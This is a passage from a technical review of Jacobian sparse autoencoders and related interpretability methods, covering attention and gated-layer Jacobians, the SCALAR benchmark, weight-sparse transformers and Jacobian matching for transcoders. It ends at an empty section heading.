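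Normalization makes the Jacobian denser. Suppose 32 latents with perpendicular decoder vectors are equally active, and an output SAE with the same dictionary reads the vector right after RMSNorm. Ignoring the overall scale, each output latent has a derivative of 31/32 with respect to the matching input latent and −1/32 with respect to each of the others, because raising one latent lengthens the whole vector and normalization then shrinks the other latents. The 992 small entries add up to 31 in absolute value, the same as the 32 large ones. Half of an L1 penalty would therefore come from a shared rescaling, which can be described by a single number per token. Treating that number as a constant would remove the small entries, but the penalty would then use an approximate Jacobian.

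### Skip connections

A transformer adds each MLP layer's output to the vector that entered the block, so the result is x + MLP(norm(x)). The path that carries x forward unchanged is the skip connection. If H is the Jacobian of the normalization step, the JSAE formula for the whole block becomes

J_active = EC + E W₂ D W₁ H C.

The new term EC contains the dot products between the active rows of the output encoder and the active columns of the input decoder. It takes little computation. Because the skip connection is linear, EC predicts both large and small changes along this path, as long as TopK selects the same latents.

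The term changes how training can lower the penalty. A feature that passes through the block unchanged contributes an entry near 1, so training can lower the penalty by representing that feature less well in the output SAE. Accidental overlaps between latents also raise the penalty. Two random unit vectors with 768 coordinates have an average absolute dot product of about 0.03, so 992 unrelated pairs would add about 29 to the sum of absolute values, nearly as much as 32 features passing through unchanged.

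Fillingham and colleagues derived this formula with DynamicTanh as the normalization step. They describe using it to train JSAEs across MLP blocks, but for those blocks they report results only for other kinds of SAE.

### Gated MLP layers

The most common gated design, SwiGLU, computes two signals for each hidden unit, u from the matrix W_up and g from the matrix W_gate. The unit's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is another smooth relative of the ReLU. A third matrix, W_down, maps the activations to the layer's output. By the product rule, a change in the input acts through both signals, so the Jacobian has two terms:

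J = W_down [diag(SiLU(g)) W_up + diag(u × SiLU′(g)) W_gate].

A JSAE would multiply this by E on the left and C on the right, and the final multiplication would be no larger than for an ordinary MLP layer. Farnik and colleagues expected the extension to be fairly easy, and they seem to be right about computing the Jacobian.

The derivatives may be less informative, though, because the slope with respect to each signal depends on the other signal. Take a unit with g = 4 and u = 3. Its activation is 11.8, and its slope is 3.16 with respect to g and 3.93 with respect to u. If u were 0, the slope with respect to g would also be 0, so the gate would look disconnected even though it would still control the effect of any later change in u.

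Now suppose one latent supplies all of g and another supplies all of u. Here is how the activation changes when we switch them off:

| Switched off | Change predicted by the Jacobian | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent for u | −11.8 | −11.8 |
| Latent for g | −12.6 | −11.8 |
| Both | −24.4 | −11.8 |

The prediction is good when either latent changes alone, but it is off by a factor of two when both change, because it counts their product twice. Farnik and colleagues tested larger changes on ordinary MLP layers by lowering one input latent at a time. The same test could miss this error on a gated layer.

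No one seems to have published results for a JSAE on a gated layer. Jaca and colleagues computed exact Jacobians for the gated layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen. The largest singular value exceeded 1 at every layer, and the average squared singular value exceeded 1 in all but the first few. They found the same pattern in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. Computing the Jacobians is therefore practical, but singular values measure a Jacobian's size, so we still don't know how sparse a gated layer's Jacobian can become.

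### The derivative of an attention head

An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position t, a head computes a query vector q_t = W_Q x_t and compares it with a key vector W_K x_s for every position s up to t. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the key's length d_h, is a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives positive weights a_ts that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average

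o_t = Σₛ a_ts V x_s,

where V is a matrix that determines what the head copies.

Changing x at an earlier position s changes the copied vector V x_s, which counts with weight a_ts. It also changes the score, which redistributes the weights. If the score for s rises slightly, a_ts changes at the rate a_ts(1 − a_ts), and every other weight a_tr changes at the rate −a_tr a_ts. Together these changes move the output at the rate a_ts(V x_s − o_t). The full derivative is therefore

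∂o_t/∂x_s = a_ts [V + (V x_s − o_t) (W_Kᵀ q_t)ᵀ / √d_h].

The first part is the value term. The second part comes from the softmax and has rank one, because redistributing the weights can only move the output toward or away from V x_s. When s = t, there is another term because x_t also sets the query and so affects every score.

### How many entries attention adds

The formula takes little compute for one pair of positions, but there are many pairs. In GPT-2 small, the dense Jacobian of an attention step has (1,024 × 768)² ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ entries, which take up the 2.25 TB listed in the table. With 32 active latents at each position, each pair of positions has at most 1,024 nonzero entries. Causal masking lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, which leaves 524,800 pairs. The total is about 5 × 10⁸ entries per sequence, or about 2 GB.

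That is over a thousand times fewer than in the dense matrix, but still about 500 times as many as for an MLP layer on the same text. Computing them all would take roughly 4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, about ten times as many as encoding the text with two SAEs of 24,576 latents each.

*SCALAR*, by Fillingham and colleagues, states in its abstract that JSAEs "cannot train effectively across transformer blocks". The paper bases this claim on the memory that the dense Jacobian would take, and its results across transformer blocks don't include a JSAE. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train one there since.

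Sampling might reduce the computation enough to make an attempt practical. The entrywise L1 norm is a sum over blocks, so training could compute the exact blocks for a random 1% of position pairs and multiply their total L1 norm by 100. This gives an unbiased estimate, unlike the random projections that fail for L1.

Researchers who compute Jacobians across attention for analysis have mostly avoided computing every pair of input and output coordinates. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes exact Jacobians of whole blocks in Llama, OLMo and Gemma models, but gives each block a single token. That token can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1, so the softmax term and all connections between positions disappear. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) keeps the other positions but considers only one direction in the output. It can then measure how strongly every input token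 affects that direction with a single backward pass, whereas the full Jacobian needs one pass per output coordinate.

### How influence falls with distance

If distant positions barely affected each other, a JSAE could penalize only nearby pairs of positions. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) assumes that the dependence on earlier tokens decays toward zero with distance, as one condition for a theorem about how similar two models' Jacobians must be. Whether penalizing only nearby pairs would be enough depends on how fast this dependence decays.

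If influence were proportional to 1/distance, for example, distances beyond 64 would account for 37% of the total influence over 1,024 positions. If it fell exponentially, by a factor of e every ten positions, they would account for about 0.2%. In the first case, a penalty limited to nearby positions would miss much of the influence, and training might move dependencies to distances the penalty doesn't cover.

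Choosing pairs by strength looks more promising. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared norm of the Jacobian from each position in a layer of Qwen3-8B to each later position in the final layer. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of the strong pairs were close together, and others involved a few critical positions that affect many later ones or respond to many earlier ones. The heatmap of this pattern covers only about 3,000 pairs per layer, or around 80 tokens, so it can't show what happens over long distances.

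Yan and colleagues also tested what the weaker pairs contribute. They used the Jacobian lens, which averages these Jacobians to read words out of a model's internal vectors, and counted how often it found the intermediate concepts needed for a task. The average score was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the strongest 20%, and 16.5 with the strongest 1%.

Attention weights are an obvious candidate for finding the strong pairs without computing every block. Maiorca and colleagues compared the total attention that each token receives with its total influence on later outputs according to the Jacobian. Across 85 documents, the average rank correlation in Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.635 when they weighted attention by the length of the vector that each head copies. That correlation is high enough for attention to guide sampling, but not to replace the Jacobian.

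### Small slopes and large changes in attention

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and one scores 10 higher than the other. The weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the slope of each weight with respect to its own score is also about 0.00005. Raising the lower score by 20 would swap the two weights, but a linear estimate from the Jacobian gives the lower weight a rise of only 0.0009, which is about 1,100 times too small. The value term is also small, because it is multiplied by the ignored position's weight of 0.00005. A penalty would therefore treat this connection as absent, even though changing one token could replace almost all of the head's output.

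Such extreme weights may be uncommon. Jaca and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is highest when a head attends equally to all positions, and found that it ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. With 1,024 visible positions, that is comparable to spreading attention evenly over 16 to 256 of them.

But the derivative of a position's attention weight with respect to its score can be tiny even when the head as a whole is far from saturated. If a position has a weight of 0.001, raising its score by 7 increases the weight to 0.52, whereas a linear estimate from the Jacobian gives 0.008. In a long text most positions have weights this small, so a near-zero derivative mostly shows that the head is not attending to that position now.

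*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) also proves that the derivative can be arbitrarily large. For example, a token whose vector is zero attends equally to every position. Moving that vector slightly shifts its attention among the other tokens, and the resulting change in output grows with the variance of their vectors. Making those vectors 10 times longer makes the change 100 times larger.

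Normalization prevents this by limiting the length of each vector. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that the maximum rate of change then grows no faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, the growth was close to n^(1/4). Jaca and colleagues found growth of roughly √n in their model. Going from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens would double the rate under n^(1/4) growth and quadruple it under √n growth, so a penalty coefficient tuned on short texts may be too strong for long ones.

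### A test on whole transformer blocks

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested how well the Jacobian predicts larger changes across whole blocks, including normalization, the skip connection and attention. Li set one active SAE latent to zero and compared the predicted and actual changes in the latents one layer later. For a public pair of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, the median error was 74% of the size of the actual change.

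Most of this error came from TopK rather than the block itself. In 84% of cases, zeroing the latent changed which latents TopK selected one layer later, but the Jacobian assumes the selection stays the same. When Li used the same derivatives to predict how every latent's score would change and then reapplied TopK, the median error fell to 12%. With ReLU SAEs, which don't limit the number of active latents, the median error was only 7.5% without this correction. A JSAE penalty also keeps the selection fixed, so it misses changes in selection in ordinary MLP layers too.

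These results are encouraging for normalization and skip connections, but they cover only part of attention. Li changed the vector at one position, held the others fixed and measured the effect at that same position, so the results don't include the effect on later tokens that attend to the changed one.

Curvature within the block also matters more when several latents change together. When Li zeroed all 16 active latents at a position, the error was 67% even after applying TopK again. Averaging derivatives at several points along the path to the changed vector reduced the error to 12% or less, but required five forward-mode passes for each set of latents.

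## How Jacobian penalties compare with other ways to get sparse connections

Farnik and colleagues judged the sparsity of a JSAE by its Jacobian, the quantity they had trained it to reduce. Fillingham and colleagues built a benchmark, SCALAR, that cuts connections between latents and measures how much the language model's predictions change, so it can compare JSAEs with methods that don't use derivatives.

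### The SCALAR benchmark

SCALAR scores a pair of SAEs, an upstream one and a downstream one later in the model. An edge links one upstream latent to one downstream latent, so two dictionaries of 512 latents have 262,144 possible edges. The score takes four steps:

1. Rank the edges by importance, using integrated gradients. This method raises the upstream latents together from zero to their actual values, averages the downstream latent's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the upstream latent's value. Fillingham and colleagues used five points on each path and combined the results from 576 samples of the training text.
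2. Keep the top n edges and cut the rest. Each downstream latent then gets its own pass through the model, with every upstream latent that no longer connects to it set to zero.
3. Compare the cut model's next-token predictions with the original model's, using the KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities match. Repeating this for 35 values of n, on 50 prompts, gives a curve.
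4. Take the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the model needs fewer edges to keep its predictions.

SCALAR ranks edges using integrated gradients, which measure how much an input latent contributes to an output latent. This ranking can differ from one based on the Jacobian, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Suppose an output latent is the square of an input latent whose value is 3. The Jacobian entry is the slope at 3, which is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the actual output of 9. Integrated gradients use the average slope between 0 and 3, which is 3, and multiplying that by the input gives 9.

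The absolute SCALAR score is the area itself, and the relative score divides it by the number of possible edges. Fillingham and colleagues warn that both can mislead. The absolute score favors small dictionaries, even densely connected ones, because they have few possible edges. The relative score improves when a dictionary gains latents that never activate. Doubling the size of the downstream dictionary by adding these dead latents would halve the relative score without changing any computation.

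The area also depends little on circuits small enough to read. The first 1,024 of the 262,144 possible edges take up 0.4% of the curve's length. Most of the area comes from circuits with tens of thousands of edges or more, where poor reconstruction by the SAEs can matter more than missing edges.

### JSAEs on a 216,000-parameter model

The test model has four layers and predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. Fillingham and colleagues trained JSAEs across each MLP layer with 12 nonzero penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.01, and reported the JSAE with the best SCALAR score for each layer. The table also includes a score from their appendix that compares the cut model with the uncut SAE pair instead of the original model, which mostly excludes reconstruction error. Lower scores are better.

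| Score (×10⁵) | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main score, TopK SAEs | 0.010 | 0.555 | 1.569 | 1.347 |
| Main score, best JSAE | 0.069 | 0.419 | 1.416 | 1.536 |
| Main score, coefficient 0.01 | 0.180 | 2.645 | 4.027 | 2.108 |
| Connections only, TopK SAEs | 0.085 | 0.422 | 1.027 | 0.386 |
| Connections only, coefficient 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.142 | 0.095 | 0.563 |

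The best JSAEs beat TopK SAEs by 24.5% in layer 1 and about 10% in layer 2, but did 14% worse in layer 3 and seven times worse in layer 0, where all the scores are small and erratic. The paper's abstract reports a total gain of 8.5%. That figure seems to come from mistakenly adding scores for layers 0 and 1, in units of 10⁴, to scores for layers 2 and 3, in units of 10⁵, without converting them. With all scores in the same unit, the totals are 3.48 for TopK and 3.44 for JSAEs, a gain of about 1%, which is well within the error.

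Choosing each coefficient by the same score used to evaluate it favors the JSAEs. However, a researcher who saw these results would turn off the penalty in layers 0 and 3, which would make the total gain about 8%.

The connections-only score shows a much larger effect. In layer 2 it falls from 1.03 to 0.095 as the coefficient rises to 0.01, while the main score rises from 1.57 to 4.03. Dividing these areas by the number of edges gives average KL divergences. The damage from cutting edges falls from 0.39 to 0.04, but the total departure from the original model grows from 0.60 to 1.54. A strong penalty therefore makes the connections easy to cut, but the SAEs they connect describe the model badly. A coefficient of 0.0033 gives the best main score, improving it by 10% and the connections-only score by 31%.

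A low connections-only score isn't good in itself, since two SAEs that returned the same vector for every token would get a perfect zero.

In layer 3, even the connections-only score got worse at every coefficient. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that their sweep may have missed the best coefficient, or that the outer layers are harder to make sparse with a Jacobian penalty. The first explanation is plausible for layer 0, where the smallest coefficient already did a lot of damage.

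### Staircase SAEs

Two SAEs trained separately may divide up the same feature differently. If one latent before a layer corresponds to three narrower latents after it, the feature needs three edges instead of one. Staircase SAEs, which Fillingham and colleagues introduce in the same paper, address this by sharing one dictionary between layers. The first SAE uses the first chunk of the dictionary, the second uses the first two chunks, and so on. Each SAE has its own biases, which can switch off earlier latents that aren't needed.

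A feature that the skip connection carries forward can then keep the same latent. This seems to happen often, since 55–75% of the active latents at a given layer come from earlier chunks. When later layers couldn't adjust the earlier chunks during training, the reuse nearly disappeared and the SAEs performed worse than ordinary ones.

Staircase SAEs have no connection penalty, so they also work across whole transformer blocks, where the memory needed for a Jacobian kept Fillingham and colleagues from training JSAEs. Here is how their scores compare with those of TopK SAEs:

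| Location | Possible edges, compared with TopK | Absolute score | Relative score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy model, transformer block 0 | 2× | 7% better | 53% better |
| Toy model, transformer block 1 | 6× | 65% worse | 73% better |
| Toy model, transformer block 2 | 12× | 107% worse | 83% better |
| Toy model, transformer block 3 | 20× | 126% worse | 89% better |
| GPT-2 small, MLP block 1 | 2× | 6% worse | 47% better |
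| GPT-2 small, MLP block 6 | 2× | 9% worse | 46% better |
| GPT-2 small, MLP block 11 | 2× | 56% worse | 22% better |

The absolute score got worse in every row except the first, so the relative gains in those rows come entirely from dividing by a larger number of possible edges. In block 3 of the toy model, the area more than doubled, but dividing it by 20 gave an 89% improvement. That is hard to distinguish from the effect of adding unused latents. The clearest success for Staircase SAEs is the toy model's first MLP block, where the area itself fell by 55%.

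The GPT-2 check was also small. It used three prompts, kept at most a million of the 600 million possible edges between two TopK SAEs, and didn't include a JSAE. The shared dictionary doesn't seem to harm the latents, though. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind from GPT-2 small, people preferred the TopK latents 348 times and the Staircase latents 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

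### Learning which connections to delete

JSAEs leave weak connections to be cut off by a threshold, whereas sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders set them to exactly zero. A cross-layer transcoder adds its latents' contributions to later layers linearly. Apart from normalization and attention, the direct effect of an upstream latent on a downstream one is therefore a fixed number, the dot product of the upstream latent's decoder vector and the downstream latent's encoder vector. Training multiplies each of these numbers by a learned mask entry of 0 or 1 and penalizes entries equal to 1. The jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

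The mask sets connections to exactly zero and uses the same pattern for every input, so a person can study one wiring diagram without choosing a prompt. This is a stricter requirement than a JSAE's penalty, and a JSAE can describe a layer whose connections depend on context. For the two-output network that swaps its connections on half of its inputs, a mask has to keep all four connections, while the penalty counts only the two that matter at each input.

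Early experiments with the masks on Pythia-70m had mixed results. The reconstruction error fell as the number of connections per latent rose, and many latents and connections made sense in a run with about 100 connections per latent. The experiments also ran into several problems:

- Many latents died during training. Ordinary dictionaries trained in the same way had this problem too, but the masked version lost even more.
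- Errors accumulated. Each dictionary reads the approximate outputs of earlier ones, so the error stayed high even when the mask kept every connection.
- Features split. A latent for animals might need a separate connection to the latent for each species, because the earlier dictionary has no general animal latent.
- The replacement model borrowed its attention patterns and normalization scales from the original. The masks therefore don't simplify how the model decides where to attend.

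A sparse graph can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can represent a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits.

### Weight-sparse transformers

JSAEs and Staircase SAEs change only the variables we use to describe a language model. If the model's computation is dense in every set of variables we might choose, a better dictionary won't make it sparse. The alternative is to train a different model that computes sparsely.

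Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers with sparse weights on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They usually kept fewer and fewer entries over the first half of training, and the sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

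They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing every deleted variable with its average value. At the same pretraining loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 variables and 9 connections. One neuron is active on opening quotation marks, and another is positive for one type of mark and negative for the other. An attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

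Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. The circuit that tracks nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The zeros here are exact, hold for every input and apply inside attention as well as MLP layers, and none of this requires a derivative. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post from the same project, describes this as the big advantage over JSAEs, because no weak connections are left over to interfere. But the Jacobian across several layers may still be dense. If each variable depends directly on four others, it can depend indirectly on 4⁶ = 4,096 variables six steps back.

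Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software could narrow this gap but probably not close it, because GPUs are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists it as a challenge to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

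Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to describe a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", mostly linear maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. This is preliminary evidence from two hand-picked examples, and the second worked less well.

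### Are the smaller circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits on three natural-language tasks, although on one of them only two of the sparse models beat the dense model. Drori also tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model should follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 variables that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 variables for choosing the right pronoun. Training would not have rewarded the model for learning the nonsense task, so the pruning must have assembled at least part of that circuit itself.

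Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the original model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they can't have captured how the model works.

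Drori set deleted variables to zero rather than to their averages, which made the circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. These results count against the pruning method and the comparison of circuit sizes that depends on it. They don't show that the sparse models are hard to understand.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, collected the text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undid most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else did not. On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had rules that passed reliably, compared with 9.6% in a sparse model from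 Drori, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Sparse training helps by this measure, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation.

### Cheaper changes to the network

In *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, Lai and Heimersheim (2025) jointly trained SAEs and a small language model on Shakespeare, adding the SAEs' losses to the model's own. They then discarded those SAEs and trained new ones on the finished model. At the same number of active latents, replacing activations with the new SAEs' reconstructions usually harmed predictions less than in a model trained without the SAE losses, though the benefit was less reliable at layer 3. The model's own loss was also slightly lower, perhaps because the extra terms reduced overfitting on a tiny dataset.

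This method makes activations easier to describe with few latents, but it doesn't limit the connections between them. Training everything together also takes much more compute, and Lai and Heimersheim don't expect the method to become popular. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) slightly adjusts the model's weights after the SAE is finished, and estimates that this is about ten million times faster.

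Another option is to make the neurons sparsely active. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) puts a TopK step inside each MLP layer of a small model trained on children's stories, so that only 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at a time. The neurons' automatic interpretability score was 0.87 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.67 for a dense model of the same width. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 while keeping the loss constant required layers only about 2.3 times as wide, a far smaller increase than sparse weights require. The connections between neurons can still be dense, but on 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to recover at least 95% of the probability the model assigned to its prediction.

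The largest model in this group is OLMo-7B, with 7 billion parameters. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every attention connection between two token positions in already trained models. Each gate either lets information through or blocks it completely. They trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near a target. OLMo kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2 kept 0.22%, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

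On the tested tasks, this reduced the number of connections between attention heads and MLP layers in a circuit by a factor of up to 100. The texts were short, 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so the share of connections needed may differ for longer texts. Unlike a JSAE, the gates limit which positions exchange information, and an open gate can still carry a dense mixture of features.

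## Matching a Jacobian instead of shrinking it

Jacobian matching trains one model to have the same Jacobian as another, whereas the penalties described so far make a Jacobian smaller or sparser. The idea predates its use in interpretability. In 2017, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Sobolev training, which fits a network to a target function's derivatives as well as its values. A year later, Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret applied Jacobian matching to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They showed that matching Jacobians is closely related to matching the two networks' outputs on noisy inputs.

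In interpretability, a transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP layer. Researchers hope that matching the layer's derivatives will make the transcoder compute its outputs the same way the layer does.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it produces the same outputs as the original by the same mechanism. Two models can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by following different steps.

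In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) explains why this is a bigger worry for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE only describes activations, so its latents still describe what the activations contain even if they are a poor choice for studying the computation. A transcoder replaces the computation itself, so it can predict the layer's outputs well on ordinary text using a different mechanism, then predict them badly on unfamiliar inputs. Each transcoder replaces a single layer and has a single nonlinearity, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the layer's, but Olah's example shows that the two can still differ.

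Olah wrote the note informally at Anthropic. He describes it as very preliminary and asks readers to treat its results like early experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Memorizing a repeated point

In the example, the original function replaces each input coordinate with its absolute value. A layer with two ReLU neurons per coordinate computes this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained to imitate this function on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly.

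Olah then made about 5% of the training data copies of one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b),

which detects p and outputs p. It also still had features for the first three coordinates, but these had rotated so that they were off at p. The original function treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorized something that the original never did.

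The sparsity penalty encourages memorizing p because a single memorizing feature can handle it, while handling it coordinate by coordinate takes three active features. Olah found that memorization depends on the product of how often the point repeats and how strongly training penalizes activations.

We compare the Jacobians at p for λ = 1 and b = 2. With these values, the memorizing feature is active only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. The table covers only those three coordinates because the absolute value has no derivative at zero.

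| | Absolute value | Memorizing feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active features at p | 3 | 1 |
| Output at (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Rows of the Jacobian | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) |
| Output at (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The outputs at p match, so the reconstruction error there is zero, but the Jacobians differ. The true Jacobian is diagonal, while the memorizing feature makes every output depend on all three inputs.

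Shrinking the transcoder's Jacobian would not fix this. With λ = 1/3 and b = 0, the feature still outputs (1, 1, 1) at p, and all nine entries of its Jacobian are 1/3. Its squared Frobenius norm is 1, compared with 3 for the true function, so a Frobenius penalty would favor the wrong mechanism. An L1 penalty would favor neither, because the L1 norm is 3 for both.

### The matching penalty

Olah adds the squared distance between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss:

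‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²_F.

In the example, the two matrices differ by 1 in each of the six off-diagonal entries, so the penalty is 6. It falls to its minimum over λ, which is 2, at λ = 1/3. It can't reach zero because a single feature always contributes a rank-one matrix and the true block has rank three.

As with other squared Frobenius norms, random probes can estimate this distance without computing either Jacobian in full. Olah uses

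K × average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

over random vectors v, where K is a constant that depends on how long the vectors are. The probe v = (1, −1, 0) shows how this detects the problem. The true Jacobian turns it into (1, −1, 0), but the memorizing feature turns it into zero, because the sum of the coordinates hasn't changed.

With this penalty, the memorizing feature essentially disappeared from Olah's transcoder, though the features for the three repeated coordinates stayed slightly rotated. Olah describes and plots this result but reports no error rates or repeated runs.

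The Jacobian is a natural target because it doesn't depend on arbitrary details of the weights, such as the order of the neurons or the scale of each hidden unit. Across many data points, it also shows which neurons are active together.

As with denoising autoencoders, noise can replace the derivative penalty. If f and g agree at x, and ε is noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, then

average of ‖f(x + ε) − g(x + ε)‖² ≈ σ²‖J_f − J_g‖²_F.

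At p, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give the memorizing feature an average squared error of about 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 on the first three coordinates. Adding noise would suit transcoders because we can run the original layer on any input. Olah's experiments use the derivative version.

### Matching the slope without the mechanism

Training can lower the matching penalty in an unhelpful way, similar to gradient masking in robustness research. Olah observed features with large weights and very negative biases. The large weights give a feature a large gradient, but the negative bias keeps it barely active, so the feature adds little to the sparsity penalty.

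We can build such a cheat for the toy model by keeping the memorizing feature and adding three correcting features, ReLU(x₁ − 0.99), ReLU(x₂ − 0.99) and ReLU(x₃ − 0.99). Each one subtracts its activation from the two outputs that its input should not affect. At p, each correcting feature has a slope of 1, so together they cancel all six wrong entries and the Jacobian matches exactly. Their activations are only 0.01, so the output is still nearly right, at (0.98, 0.98, 0.98). But the correction for x₁ switches off once x₁ drops below 0.99. At (0.9, 1, 1) the transcoder is memorizing again, and its output is (0.88, 0.89, 0.89).

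An L1 penalty on activations favors this solution, since its activations add up to 1.03 and those of the honest solution add up to 3. Counting active features would favor the honest solution, which has three while the cheat has four. Olah therefore applies the penalty to the tanh of each activation, which levels off for large values and so brings the penalty closer to a count. Olah also suggests penalizing the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian. When a feature is active, this size is the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. The sizes add up to 3 for the honest solution and about 7.2 for the cheat. Olah doesn't test this second penalty in the note.

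Noise would also expose this cheat, because a typical step of 0.1 is ten times larger than the region where the corrections work.

### How faithful are real transcoders?

We can measure how well two Jacobians match without training on that measurement. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each flattened into a vector. It is 1 if the matrices are equal up to a positive scale factor. In the toy model, the alignment between the absolute value and the memorizing feature at p is 3/(√3 × 3) ≈ 0.58.

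In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured alignment in an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. Larger transcoders seemed to match the original layer less well than smaller ones. Memorization could explain this, since a larger dictionary has more room for features that each handle one common input, but the researchers didn't test this.

Lindsey and colleagues point to another limit on transcoders. Each active feature contributes a matrix of rank one, so a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank 50 at most. They instead replace the features with linear maps that switch on and off. In their best runs on another model, each map had a rank between 32 and 512, so a few active maps could together have a much higher rank than 50 features. At the same number of active units, mixtures of these maps had substantially higher alignment than transcoders.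 The maps are harder to interpret, though, because the direction a map writes in can change with its input, while a feature's direction is fixed. They describe their results as preliminary.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined which features produce the alignment. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, a public transcoder's alignment with the MLP layer was about 0.3. When they split the transcoder's features into those that copy a single neuron and all the others, the copies alone also had an alignment of about 0.3, and the others alone had about 0.05. They found a similar pattern in the late layers of all six Gemma transcoders they tested this way.

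Matching the layer's Jacobian favors features that copy neurons, because the Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron and each copy reproduces one of those terms. A feature that combined several neurons could also contribute to the match, but the features that are not copies contribute very little. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, as many as the transcoder has active features, gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

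The other features also depend more on the random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about 256,000 features twice, from different random starts. About 20,400 features appeared in both runs, and 12,600 of those were neuron copies.

Some of the remaining features are nonetheless easy to interpret. The researchers looked for features that detect common word pairs, such as "social security". For 76% of 1,500 pairs, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair. This almost never happened for single neurons. The researchers are unsure whether the original model represents such pairs as separate features, so a feature with a clear meaning may not be part of the layer's mechanism.

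All of this evidence concerns small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether the transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions, such as switching off a feature. It also seems that no one has published results from using the matching penalty to train a transcoder for a real language model. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the penalty only as a proposed solution.

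### How close should the match be?

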